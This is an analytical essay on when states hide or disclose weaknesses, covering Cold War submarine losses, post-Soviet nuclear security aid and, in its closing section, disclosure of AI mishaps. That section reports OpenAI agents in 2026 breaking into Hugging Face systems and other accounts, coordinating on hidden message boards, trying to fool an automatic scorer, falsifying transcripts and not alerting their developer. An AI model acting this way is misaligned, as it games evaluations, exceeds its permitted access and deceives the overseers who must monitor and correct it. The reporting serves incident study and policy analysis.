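The United States twice told the Soviet Union that it had lost a submarine, but hid information that could help an enemy find or sink its others. A state trying to protect its bargaining position should instead hide that it has become weaker. At least for the first few decades, the concealment looks like ordinary military secrecy.

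The Thresher records stayed closed long after the Cold War ended. The Navy began reviewing them for release in 1998, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and the Thresher class had been retired. In 2012, with up to 75 per cent declassified, it decided not to publish them and told people to file requests instead, according to Lawfare. By 2020 the public had seen 19 of more than 1,700 pages of testimony, the U.S. Naval Institute (2020) reported. A group of researchers sued, and the Navy eventually released all 1,700 pages, with some redactions. Habit, paperwork or embarrassment is a more plausible reason for this later secrecy than fear of what an enemy might learn.

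### How the United States found K-129

K-129 was a diesel-powered Soviet submarine with three nuclear missiles. It left Kamchatka for a patrol area near Hawaii and sank in mid-March 1968 with 98 men on board. When it missed its scheduled radio checks, the Soviet navy searched its expected route with ships, submarines and aircraft, but found nothing and gave up.

A sinking submarine is loud because its hull collapses under pressure and its weapons may explode. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in sea water and can cross an ocean. If one listening station records a bang 100 seconds before another, the source is about 150 kilometres closer to the first. The source therefore lies somewhere on a curve, and a third station gives a second curve that crosses the first near the wreck.

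Books from the 1970s credit SOSUS, the Navy's network of underwater microphones on the sea floor, with finding K-129. But a U.S. Naval Institute article on the salvage says that SOSUS missed the sinking and that an Air Force system for detecting nuclear explosions picked it up. Nobody understood the recordings at first. Malcolm Toon, a former American ambassador to Moscow, told Russian officials in the 1990s that the Soviet search had alerted the United States. Once alerted, analysts went back through the recordings and worked out a position, and the submarine Halibut towed a camera over the area until it found the wreck.

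The Soviet navy's search for 98 men unavoidably revealed that it had lost them. Because it searched the wrong part of the ocean, it also revealed that it did not know where they were. From about May 1968, the United States therefore knew more about the accident than the Soviet government did.

Washington protected this advantage by keeping quiet. If it had announced the wreck's position, Moscow would have learned how well the sensors worked and could have guarded the site. Aid, Burr and Blanton (2010) point out in *Project Azorian* that when the CIA released its internal history of the salvage in 2010, the history still did not explain how the agency had learned of the sinking.

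### Raising part of the wreck

The boat was nearly obsolete. *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (Bennett, 2024) explains that the United States wanted its contents, especially a nuclear missile and the cipher equipment. The Soviets had probably changed their codes as soon as the submarine disappeared, but a working cipher machine might still have helped American codebreakers read other Soviet naval messages, which they had failed to do for years.

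The wreck lay more than 16,000 feet down, and the CIA first put the chance of raising it at 10 per cent. The billionaire Howard Hughes lent his name to a cover story about deep-sea mining, and a Pennsylvania shipyard built the Hughes Glomar Explorer to lift the wreck with a giant claw. In 1972 the deputy secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the Navy all recommended cancelling the project, but President Nixon kept it going. The three officials thought it was expensive and politically risky, and that the CIA had overestimated what it would learn.

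Nixon approved the mission in June 1974 on condition that the ship not start work until he had returned from a summit in Moscow. He left Moscow on 3 July, and the ship reached the site on the 4th. Two Soviet vessels then watched it for almost two weeks without realising what it was doing. The crew stacked crates on the helicopter deck to stop anyone from landing.

During the lift, part of the claw broke and most of the submarine fell back to the sea floor. The ship recovered about 38 feet of the bow, a little under a third of the 132-foot wreck described in the CIA's *The Exposing of Project Azorian*. William Colby, the CIA director at the time, later wrote that the missiles and codes had fallen with the rest. But in *Project MATADOR*, a secret memorandum of June 1975, Kissinger told President Ford that the recovered part had been significant enough to justify planning a second mission.

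### What the two governments said after the leak

In December 1974 a Soviet naval attaché told an American officer at a party that the Soviet government knew about the attempt. "If you go back there it would mean war," he said. On 7 February 1975, the day after Ford approved preparations for the second mission, the Los Angeles Times printed a garbled account of the first mission. Colby persuaded other editors to hold the story for a few weeks, but the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast it on 18 March.

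Ford met his advisers the next morning. According to the White House minutes, *Matador Meeting* (1975), Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to acknowledge the bare facts. He called the operation a major American accomplishment and warned that people would take "no comment" as confirmation anyway. Colby disagreed, warning that an admission would force Moscow to react. He recalled the American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down in 1960. President Eisenhower had admitted responsibility for that flight, and Khrushchev had then wrecked a summit in Paris.

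Ford took Colby's advice. On 29 March the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave Kissinger a private note. In it the Soviet government referred to its submarine that had sunk in 1968, asked what had happened to the sailors' bodies, and demanded an end to the salvage. The note relied only on press reports, so Moscow could complain without revealing what else it knew.

Kissinger considered giving Dobrynin the names of three sailors whose bodies the Americans had identified. But in *Soviet Query on Submarine Salvage*, Kissinger (1975) advised Ford that "any official, written confirmation by me would challenge the Soviets," and that even if they did nothing at first, they could bring it up whenever it suited them. He proposed telling Dobrynin orally that the United States did not confirm, deny or comment on alleged intelligence activities.

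According to *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1975), Kissinger assured Dobrynin on 3 April that the United States would conduct no operations involving Soviet submarines, now or in the future. In the same conversation, Kissinger pressed him to set a date for the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to visit America. If Dobrynin's record is right, Kissinger made this promise too early, because preparations for the second mission continued until June. Officials kept preparing partly because stopping suddenly would have confirmed the story and partly because they still hoped to go. They gave up after a Soviet tug took up station over the wreck, and Ford cancelled the project on 16 June.

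Fear of a public quarrel influenced what officials said in private, and both governments helped to avoid one, much as they had kept quiet about Soviet pilots in Korea. Embarrassment is a weaker explanation for the American silence. The CIA was facing investigations into domestic spying and assassination plots, and Bennett finds that the leak improved its reputation. If the CIA had cared only about its image, it would have had good reason to claim credit.

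The Soviet government had more to be embarrassed about. To protest loudly, it would have had to admit that it had lost a submarine with nuclear missiles, failed to find it, and sent ships to watch while the Americans lifted part of it. This is a guess about motive, because no Soviet record of why the government stayed silent in 1968 has come to light in the American files.

### Neither confirm nor deny

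Harriet Ann Phillippi, a reporter for Rolling Stone, asked the CIA in 1975 for its records on Colby's attempts to stop the story. American law seemed to allow three answers. An agency could release the records, say it had none, or say it had some but was entitled to withhold them. Each answer would reveal whether the records existed. Walter Lloyd, who had managed the project's cover story, invented a fourth answer, which was that the CIA would neither confirm nor deny having such records, but that any it did have would be secret.

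Lawyers now call this a Glomar response, after the ship. It is a deliberate form of pooling, in which an agency gives the same answer whether or not it has relevant records, so an adversary learns nothing from the answer. For this to work, the agency must also refuse to answer when the truth is harmless. If it denied false stories and declined to comment only on true ones, an adversary could infer from each refusal that the story was true.

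A federal appeals court accepted the CIA's position in 1976, according to Aid and colleagues. Phillippi won the release of 16 documents in full and 134 in part, out of some 128,000 that the CIA admitted to holding on the project. In 1981 the court let the agency withhold the rest. By then several accounts of the salvage were circulating. In one, the CIA had raised the whole submarine and leaked a story of partial failure to hide its success. The judges thought the agency might still have something to hide, or might want to hide from adversaries "the fact that it has nothing to hide." They also cited Khrushchev's reaction to the U-2 admission as evidence that official confirmation could do harm even after the press had published the facts.

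Seventeen years of official silence made it harder for the United States to clear itself later. Some Russians came to believe that an American submarine, the Swordfish, had rammed K-129. In 1992 the director of the CIA gave President Boris Yeltsin a film of the sailors' burial at sea, and in 1995 an American official handed over the Swordfish's log, which placed the submarine off Vladivostok at the time. Many Russians remained unconvinced, and some still think that the CIA recovered the entire boat.

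### How much could one submarine matter?

The bargaining account explains Soviet silence only if losing K-129 made Moscow noticeably weaker. In the earlier model, a state that hides an accident gains at most the amount by which the accident lowers its chance of winning. Suppose that losing one old submarine lowered the Soviet chance by 0.002, an invented figure that may be too high for a boat with three missiles. Concealment would then gain Moscow at most one five-hundredth of whatever the two sides were disputing. If their combined losses from war were 0.2 on the same scale, the United States would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that the submarine had been lost before it made sense to press for that extra share.

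India's position during the Doklam stand-off was different because the Arihant was its only submarine with nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had many other such submarines, as well as bombers and land-based missiles.

A fault common to a whole class of submarines would matter more. If a defect kept twenty boats in port and the effects simply added up, the loss would be 0.04, and the United States would need to be only about 83 per cent sure before pressing. The Thresher comes closest to this case because its sister boats shared its design. The American government announced the sinking and withheld the technical details, as one would expect if it were worried about the rest of the fleet. But those details would have been as useful to an enemy in wartime as to a negotiator in peacetime, so the government could have kept them secret for either reason.

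For the other boats, the documents mention codes, missiles, patrols and sensors far more often than negotiating terms. Neither Ford's advisers nor the Soviet leaders who met in 1986 suggested that losing a submarine would weaken their side in a negotiation.

### K-219 and the message to Reagan

On 3 October 1986, missile fuel leaked into one of K-219's launch tubes and exploded while the submarine was on patrol near Bermuda. The explosion and fire killed three men. The boat surfaced with two reactors and about 30 nuclear warheads on board, and a young sailor, Sergei Preminin, died shutting the reactors down by hand. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan were due to meet in Reykjavik on 11 October. Less than six months earlier, the Soviet government had badly damaged its reputation by delaying news of the Chernobyl disaster.

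Gorbachev sent Reagan a message about the submarine fire. The National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, dates it to 3 October, but Reagan (1986), in *Diary Entry*, put it on the 4th and added, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The Soviet news agency TASS reported the fire about two hours later. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986) described it as the first accident of its kind that Moscow had officially confirmed. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, called a 24-hour delay "pretty good", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Stricken Soviet Sub `Dead in Water'* (1986).

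The Soviet government had almost no chance of hiding the accident aboard K-219. Stars and Stripes (1986) reported that American patrol planes circled the submarine all weekend and that the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told reporters that photographs showed hatches blown off and a hole in the side. The crew of an American tug watched the submarine sink on 6 October.

Suppose a state gains 0.002 if concealment works and loses 0.01 through damaged trust if it fails. Concealment is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. With a burning submarine on the surface and American aircraft overhead, discovery was almost certain. The possible loss was also much larger than usual, because Gorbachev would have arrived in Reykjavik to discuss nuclear disarmament days after being caught hiding a nuclear accident.

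The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met on the day of the sinking, and its top-secret working record survives (Politburo, 1986). Gorbachev told his colleagues that their quick report had brought results, since Reagan had thanked them and offered help. He proposed informing the Americans, the IAEA and TASS again. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, insisted on a TASS statement so that Soviet citizens would know too. Gorbachev later turned to his proposals for Reykjavik.

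The leaders also worried about secrets. Gorbachev asked twice what the Americans could learn by raising the boat, and Dobrynin reminded him that they had already raised part of another submarine in the Pacific. The head of the navy, Vladimir Chernavin, replied that the design was old and contained nothing new. The crew had removed the codes, but punch cards for the missiles might still be in a safe. American officials also said there was little of military significance to learn from such an old vessel, according to the White House's *News Summary* (1986), a digest of press reports.

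So K-219 was an easy secret to give up, but Moscow still did not tell all of it. Chernavin said that corrosion would eventually release radioactivity, but only a limited amount, which would not reach the surface. Gorbachev first suggested mentioning possible contamination at great depth. Gromyko wanted to add that it would not be dangerous, and Gorbachev then proposed saying only that experts were studying the consequences. By the end of the meeting, Gorbachev wanted the message to rule out contamination altogether and to say that the Soviet Union was preparing further measures at the site, to discourage an American salvage attempt.

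In this case, Moscow told the Americans what they needed to know to stay calm and withheld facts that might alarm them. A foreign government near a damaged reactor will test the air and water whatever it is told, so an early message mainly affects whether it trusts the next one. An early message also makes arriving ships and aircraft less likely to frighten anyone. According to the National Security Archive, this was the first such accident in which Moscow did not treat nearby American activity as a provocation.

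### Komsomolets and Kursk

Chernobyl, the summit and the American planes all pushed Gorbachev towards telling Reagan about K-219, so that case cannot show which of them mattered most. The loss of the Komsomolets helps a little, because no summit with the United States was days away. This experimental submarine, the only one of its type, caught fire and sank in the Norwegian Sea on 7 April 1989. Its design was far more valuable than K-219's, but Gorbachev still wrote promptly to President Bush, Margaret Thatcher and Norway's prime minister, ruling out a nuclear explosion or pollution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Sub Radiation Peril, Soviets Say*.

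Soviet officials would not say whether the boat carried nuclear weapons, and at first they gave no death toll. Ships and aircraft stayed over the wreck to protect the Soviet claim to it. Moscow had learned to announce an accident while guarding the hardware, which it had failed to do with K-129.

But the rival could see this accident too. American and Norwegian officials were talking to reporters on the day of the fire, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Sub Suffers Accident Off Norway*. Neither case shows what Gorbachev would have done if a submarine had sunk undetected with its reactor safely shut down.

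A government may hide the facts of a submarine accident even when it leaves a reactor on the seabed. Norwegian seismologists recorded the explosions that sank the Russian submarine Kursk in August 2000. The Russian navy waited two days to announce the accident and gave the wrong date for it. Officials then suggested a collision with a foreign submarine and delayed accepting foreign help for the rescue. All 118 men aboard died. Relations with the West were much better than in 1986, so fear of blame at home is a likelier motive than bargaining. In 2002 Russian investigators concluded that one of the Kursk's own torpedoes had exploded.

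## Why post-Soviet Russia showed its nuclear security weaknesses to the United States

The Russian navy was slow to admit the loss of the Kursk in August 2000, but American specialists were already working at some of its bases. The navy had asked the United States in 1998 to help protect its nuclear warheads, and it let the Americans inspect the fences, gates and guard towers around them. For about twenty years, Russia admitted to its former enemy that it could not properly guard its nuclear weapons and materials, which needs explaining if states generally hide weaknesses from rivals.

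Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar amendment in November 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow. The amendment led to the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, under which the United States paid to secure and destroy weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Many early supporters saw the aid as an emergency response to fears of a loss of control over the weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*.

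*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, says the Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear weapons when it collapsed and may have produced 200 tonnes of plutonium. Eight kilograms are enough for a bomb. Soviet nuclear security had depended on closed cities, constant surveillance of workers and severe punishments, and it weakened as the state did.

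### What the United States paid for

Annual spending on this kind of aid grew from $400 million to more than $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) puts the total that Congress authorised between 1992 and 2006 at about $9 billion. About $1.3 billion went to protecting nuclear materials in Russia and other countries, and another $920 million to securing Russian warheads.

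Much of the rest paid for destroying weapons. By May 2013 the programme had deactivated 7,616 warheads, or 82 per cent of its target for 2018, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). The programme had also destroyed 33 ballistic-missile submarines. These totals include weapons from other former Soviet states.

Security work usually came in two stages. Workers first bricked up windows, strengthened doors and put seals on containers, and managers required two people to be present whenever anyone handled nuclear material. Later they added motion detectors, cameras, alarm stations and computerised inventories. At a warhead site, the first stage cost about $1 million and both stages together about $10 million.

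### What Russia had to reveal

The Americans did not want to pay for security upgrades they could not check. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) explains that the Department of Energy wanted to enter each building to confirm what material it held, design the security system, and make sure that Russian staff installed and used it properly. Before a full upgrade at a warhead site, specialists also looked for gaps in the site's security, so Russia was helping its former enemy to study its weak points.

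Russia also revealed problems by accepting other kinds of aid. Its Defence Ministry accepted alcohol tests, drug tests and polygraphs for the people who guarded or handled warheads. It said it could not afford the railway charges for moving warheads to be dismantled, so the United States paid for 153 shipments. In 1995 the two sides also began a computer system to track all of Russia's nuclear weapons, but in 2001 the ministry limited it to warheads it planned to dismantle.

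A state that receives money to fix its weaknesses has a reason to exaggerate them. After the Soviet collapse, Russian officials said that a shortage of secure storage might stop them from dismantling warheads. American agencies could not confirm the shortage, but the United States agreed in 1992 to help design a new storage facility at Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals. In 1998 Russian officials said they had found enough space to last until the facility opened, though that space was unsuitable for long-term use. The original claim may have been true, but demanding access also gave the United States a way to check whether Russia needed the help.

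### How contact built access

American and Russian weapons laboratories started with small projects. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an audit from 1996, describes a joint programme that spent $14 million in its first two years. The programme improved controls at two research reactors, then supplied several defence plants with monitors that could detect someone carrying nuclear material out. In 1996 it began more projects inside the nuclear weapons complex. Staff from each country visited the other's facilities, and the Russians saw how American facilities protected their own material, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020).

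The navy opened up in a similar order. American work began in 1996 at a store of submarine reactor fuel near Murmansk, and two years later the navy asked for help with warheads. By January 2003 the Department of Energy had improved security at 33 of the 36 warhead sites where the navy wanted help, and its staff had visited most of them. These sequences suggest that earlier contacts made later ones easier, but the navy may simply have needed more help as its budget shrank.

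The branch of the Defence Ministry responsible for warheads was much less open. It told the Pentagon that it needed 123 kilometres of fencing for 52 places, but did not say where they were. By spring 2002 it had reported putting up 42 kilometres, again without saying where, and had let the Americans visit only two sites, for demonstrations. American officials told GAO that the difference might be because the navy was dealing with civilians from the Department of Energy, while the ministry was dealing with soldiers. They also suggested that Russian law may have treated the ministry's storage sites as more sensitive.

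The navy and the ministry belonged to the same state and faced the same rival, so Russia's bargaining position alone cannot easily explain the difference between them. Each organisation's habits and relationships probably explain much of it.

### Where the Americans could not go

By January 2003 the U.S. Department of Energy had finished work on 85 of 110 buildings at civilian sites and naval fuel stores. In the weapons complex, a network of ten closed cities, it had finished 14 of 133 buildings and could not enter 98 of them. Most of Russia's weapons-usable material was there. At Sarov, where Russia built and dismantled warheads, American equipment arrived in 1998, but installation stalled because Russia would not let the experts in, RFE/RL reported.

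In September 2001 the two governments signed an agreement specifying who could visit sensitive sites, how often and for how long. The Department of Energy expected the agreement to open more buildings, but in some cases it reduced access. Russia's atomic energy ministry used it to turn away GAO auditors in July 2002 because they were not on the access list.

Informal workarounds were more promising. At Snezhinsk, another closed city, American specialists used photographs and video to assess part of a building they could not enter. They also proposed building new central stores so that Russia could move material out of its secret buildings. Trucks, railcars and containers were easier still, because the Americans could inspect them outside the closed cities. But by 2003 they had used photographs and video for only one building. In 2007 Russia was still refusing help, even on less intrusive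 terms, at two warhead factories that held hundreds of tonnes of nuclear material.

The United States also set limits. In January 2003 it stopped further help to most sites that handled warheads for deployment or training, including submarine piers, because better security there might make Russian forces more effective. It did this even though the Russian navy had been willing to show its weaknesses at such sites.

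### The argument over Mayak

The storage facility at Mayak caused disputes about money and secrets. In 1996 the Pentagon expected to pay half the cost, up to $275 million. Russia did not pay its share, and by 1999 the American estimate had risen to $413 million for a building half the planned size. In 2003 the United States planned to spend $385 million, according to GAO testimony.

American officials wanted proof that the plutonium in the store at Mayak came from dismantled warheads. Russian negotiators would allow measurements to confirm that it was weapons-grade, but they planned to reshape every piece before it arrived. They refused to let the Americans measure the pieces before they were reshaped, partly because of what the measurements might reveal. They also said they wanted to keep sensitive information from the IAEA, whose members include many countries without nuclear weapons.

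Once the plutonium was in the store, Russia was prepared to be much more open. A 1999 draft agreement would have let American monitors visit six times a year, choose up to 120 storage shafts at random each year and scan a container from each. Russia would also have promised not to remove any material, except in an emergency, without first negotiating assurances that it would not go back into weapons. The Americans would have learned how much plutonium was in the store and whether it stayed there, but not what shape it had been in a warhead. Keeping the shape secret looks like ordinary military secrecy.

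The project became harder in 2002, when Russia began allowing no more than ten Americans working on it in the region at a time. According to the environmental group Bellona, the atomic energy minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, said in a letter the next year that the store would hold only 25 tonnes of plutonium, about a quarter of its capacity, and no highly enriched uranium.

### Why the biological laboratories stayed closed

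In the 1970s, the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons but secretly continued its own programme, which employed 60,000 people at more than 50 sites. President Yeltsin admitted this in 1992 and announced the end of the programme. Russia did not then disclose where all the laboratories were or what they held.

Security at Russia's biological sites was often poor. At one former weapons site, a lock and a piece of string pressed into wax protected a room of dangerous pathogens. Thieves could carry out a sample undetected and grow more elsewhere. But by late 2002 the Pentagon had security projects at only four of the 49 biological sites where the United States and Russia did joint research. Two of the four were Vector, which held smallpox, and Obolensk, which held genetically engineered anthrax, so Russia did not hide all of its most dangerous collections.

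Russia's Health Ministry kept American security programmes out of its five anti-plague institutes. According to American defence officials, the ministry feared that taking part would amount to admitting that the institutes had worked on weapons. Four former military laboratories were also closed to the programmes. Russia was transferring one of them to the Education Ministry, and the Pentagon hoped civilian ownership would make cooperation possible.

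Russia declared a chemical weapons stockpile of 40,000 tonnes in 1998, and international inspectors visited it regularly. American officials had good access to the two storage sites they were helping to protect, and they attributed this to the declaration and the inspections. Asking for help to protect a declared stockpile reveals only that its security is poor, while asking for help to protect a secret laboratory also reveals that the laboratory exists.

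This resembles Iraq's problem in the 1990s, when admitting more about its old programmes would have exposed its earlier lies. Russia could also have lost aid. The United States suspended new contracts for eight months in 2002 because it would not certify that Russia was complying with arms control agreements. Some of the delay came from divided authority rather than concealment. Nine Russian government bodies controlled the biological sites, and the Pentagon could not find one with the authority to negotiate for all of them.

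### How the cooperation ended

The programme's legal agreement of June 1992 expired in June 2013. Work on nuclear materials continued under another agreement, but Russia phased out joint work with its Defence Ministry, according to the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*.

At a meeting in December 2014, Russian officials told their American counterparts that they were ending American cooperation with Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, and American access to its facilities (*White House Reviewing Nuclear Budget*, Arms Control Today, 2015). The press had already reported the plan, as Roth noted before the meeting in *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between U.S. and Russia Takes Another Hit*. GAO describes the decision as a response to American sanctions over Ukraine. From the 2015 budget onwards, Congress largely barred the Department of Energy from paying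 for new work in Russia.

The split between Russia and the United States widened in the autumn of 2016, when Moscow suspended an agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium and ended two others on nuclear research, according to Hecker (2016), a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory. By 2020 American officials had little idea how well Russia was protecting its nuclear material.

### Testing the explanations

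Russia's openness has four plausible explanations: the weakness was already visible, American aid was worth more than anything Russia lost in bargaining, both governments feared theft by someone else, and their rivalry had eased. All four conditions held in the 1990s, so evidence from those years doesn't show which ones mattered. The end of the cooperation helps narrow them down, because a condition that had not changed by 2014 cannot explain why Russia stopped.

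| Explanation | What it predicts for 2013–14 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness was already visible | No change, since the Americans already knew about it | Russia closed the sites anyway |
| Aid outweighed the bargaining loss | Russia leaves as it needs less help | Most of the equipment was in place by 2014 |
| The feared thief was a third party | No change while the danger lasts | Russia stopped although a risk of theft remained |
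| Rivalry had eased | Russia leaves when the rivalry returns | Most of the work ended after the Ukraine sanctions |

The Soviet collapse had made it obvious that Russia might struggle to guard its weapons. Smuggling also left evidence abroad. In January 2007, for example, the press reported that Georgia had seized about 100 grams of highly enriched uranium from a Russian citizen. But satellites could not show a broken alarm or an unreliable guard, and Russia disclosed details that the Americans could not easily have learned on their own. The fact that the general problem was already visible therefore explains why Russia admitted it better than it explains why Russia let Americans inspect individual sites.

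Russia could disclose its weak nuclear security with little harm to its bargaining position because the fear was of theft by a third party. A bad fence around a plutonium store, like the loss of one old submarine, would make almost no difference to a war with the United States, which had plenty of plutonium of its own, so Russia gained little by hiding it. As an invented example, suppose the two countries had a dispute worth $100 billion to Russia, and bad fences cut Russia's chance of winning a war by a thousandth. Hiding them would be worth at most $100 million, far less than the $920 million that the United States spent on Russian warhead security. A broken missile force would have been harder to reveal because it would have reduced Russia's chance of winning by much more.

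The danger of theft remained when the cooperation ended. Experts whom GAO interviewed for its 2020 report still thought that insiders were the greatest threat to Russia's nuclear materials. A shared enemy was therefore not enough to keep the nuclear sites open. It was also not enough to open the anti-plague institutes, even though terrorists might have wanted what was inside.

Russia's need for aid better explains when it cooperated and when it stopped. Russia was desperately short of money in the 1990s but much richer by 2013. The Deep Cuts Commission's *US Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* notes that almost all the major equipment installations were complete when Russia pulled out in 2014. The United States also planned to hand over full responsibility to Russia by January 2018, so Russia was giving up only a few more years of help.

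But Russia still stood to gain from the cooperation. At one site the United States had set aside $1 million to move the guards closer to the material they protected and $300,000 for new security software. Russia ended the cooperation before signing the contracts. A fall in the value of aid explains why Russia could do without the money, but not why it turned the money down when it did.

Renewed rivalry best explains when the cooperation ended. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia-US Nuclear Cooperation Implodes* notes that the cooperation had survived earlier disputes over missile defence and Georgia. Either those disputes were too mild to end it, or Russia still needed the help too much at the time. But rivalry over Ukraine cannot explain the whole decline, because the work with the Defence Ministry had lapsed in 2013, before Russia annexed Crimea.

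Even the return of rivalry does not show that Russia was hiding weakness to get better terms. The nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn told PRI (2015) that it was no longer politically viable for Russian leaders to present their country as weak and in need of American help. That sounds more like avoiding embarrassment at home than bargaining. Russia may also have wanted to retaliate for the sanctions by taking away something Washington valued.

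The cooperation that continued after 2014 supports the first of these readings. Russia's nuclear regulator kept working with American specialists on security rules, and the two sides shared the costs. GAO's interviewees expected Russia to insist on being an equal partner in any future work and not to want to look like a recipient of American money. Russia seems to have objected to being cast as a poor country receiving help at least as much as to talking about nuclear security.

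Russia probably opened its nuclear sites because it needed the money and had little to lose by letting a country that was no longer an enemy see how poorly they were guarded. It closed them once it needed less money and the hostility had returned. But this is only one case, and Russia's need for aid fell over the same years in which relations worsened, so the case cannot show how open Russia would have been if only one of the two had changed.

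### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The present rivalry between the United States and China over AI meets only one of the four conditions, and that one only in part.

- A failed AI system is usually harder for outsiders to see than Russia's weakness was.
- Neither government depends on the other's money to repair its systems, so aid is unlikely to make up for worse bargaining terms.
- Both have reason to fear that criminals or terrorists will steal a powerful model, but each also has reason to fear theft by the other.
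- The rivalry has not eased, even though the two governments have agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

Russia could show the United States that its plutonium was poorly guarded without inviting theft, because the United States had no use for stolen Russian plutonium. A rival in AI, by contrast, could use copied model weights immediately, so a government that revealed poor security around its best model would be exposing that weakness to a likely thief.

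The case of the biological laboratories suggests that a state must also be able to show a weakness without exposing something else it wants to hide. A company that explains why its model failed may reveal how it trained the model, or that it was working on a secret military project. The methods that Russia and the United States tried at sensitive sites might help. The Americans studied photographs of a building they could not enter, and engineers could similarly reproduce a fault in an older model and show that to outsiders.

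Some security problems are also easier to discuss because governments could compare how they screen staff or detect someone copying files without revealing where their own protection had failed. Russia and the United States kept up a few such exchanges after 2014, when American teams could no longer visit most of the sites they had helped to protect.

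## What has been disclosed about AI mishaps, and to whom

American specialists learned about Russia's nuclear security by visiting the sites. Nobody has that kind of access to another country's AI systems, so outsiders know about AI mishaps mostly from what companies, their victims and a few governments choose to disclose. Most of the known serious cases date from 2026 and involve one American company, OpenAI. Its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers during training and testing.

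### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into some of Hugging Face's main systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring caught them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that AI agents carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but at the time did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

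Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. Two days later a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI server name during its investigation. OpenAI admitted its role the next day in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026).

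A company that knew it was responsible might also have called on 17 July, to find out how much Hugging Face had discovered. But OpenAI left the tests running until after the alert of 19 July, which it is unlikely to have done if it had known what the agents were doing, so its early silence looks like ignorance. It told Hugging Face on the same day that it obtained evidence. By then it had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face held evidence that pointed to OpenAI.

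The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that OpenAI's first admission did not say what data the agents had reached or how long they had been inside Hugging Face's systems. A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post, according to Fortune (2026). In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. The cloud company Modal confirmed that the agents had exploited a customer's faulty code but said they had not compromised its own platform, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

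### What the August reports added

On 26 August OpenAI published its full report, and two outside groups published their own investigation. The most damaging new disclosure in OpenAI's report was that its staff had missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using such a board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. The responders shut it down and told its maker about the flaw, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

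OpenAI writes that the significance of the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time." India's political leaders also reportedly learned late about the Arihant. If agents had attacked a foreign government in early July, OpenAI's leaders could have sincerely denied it even though their own staff had much of the evidence.

The outside investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had said in July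 that its models were after the answers to a test.

The investigators worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days and focused on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. According to Basu (2026), in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, they also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and these agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong.

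The agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined. Basu reports that only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI to what the others were doing, and none did. Payne's models had also kept quiet about accidents, but they were dealing with an opponent rather than their own developer.

OpenAI still did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, and its report, unlike Hugging Face's, included no code (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Some of the withheld details could help an attacker, but others might only have embarrassed OpenAI or helped its competitors. The American navy was similarly selective in what it disclosed about the Thresher.

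### What outsiders found afterwards

In August OpenAI wrote that on 13 May an agent used one publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that agents had gone further on the same day in May, breaking into two users' accounts and using them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers, according to the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe, in *再添新线索* (2026). This resembled a search for a way into the servers, although nobody found evidence that it worked or was part of the July attack.

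OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May events in August and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. Hugging Face, the victim, therefore knew more than the public did. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the behaviour in May.

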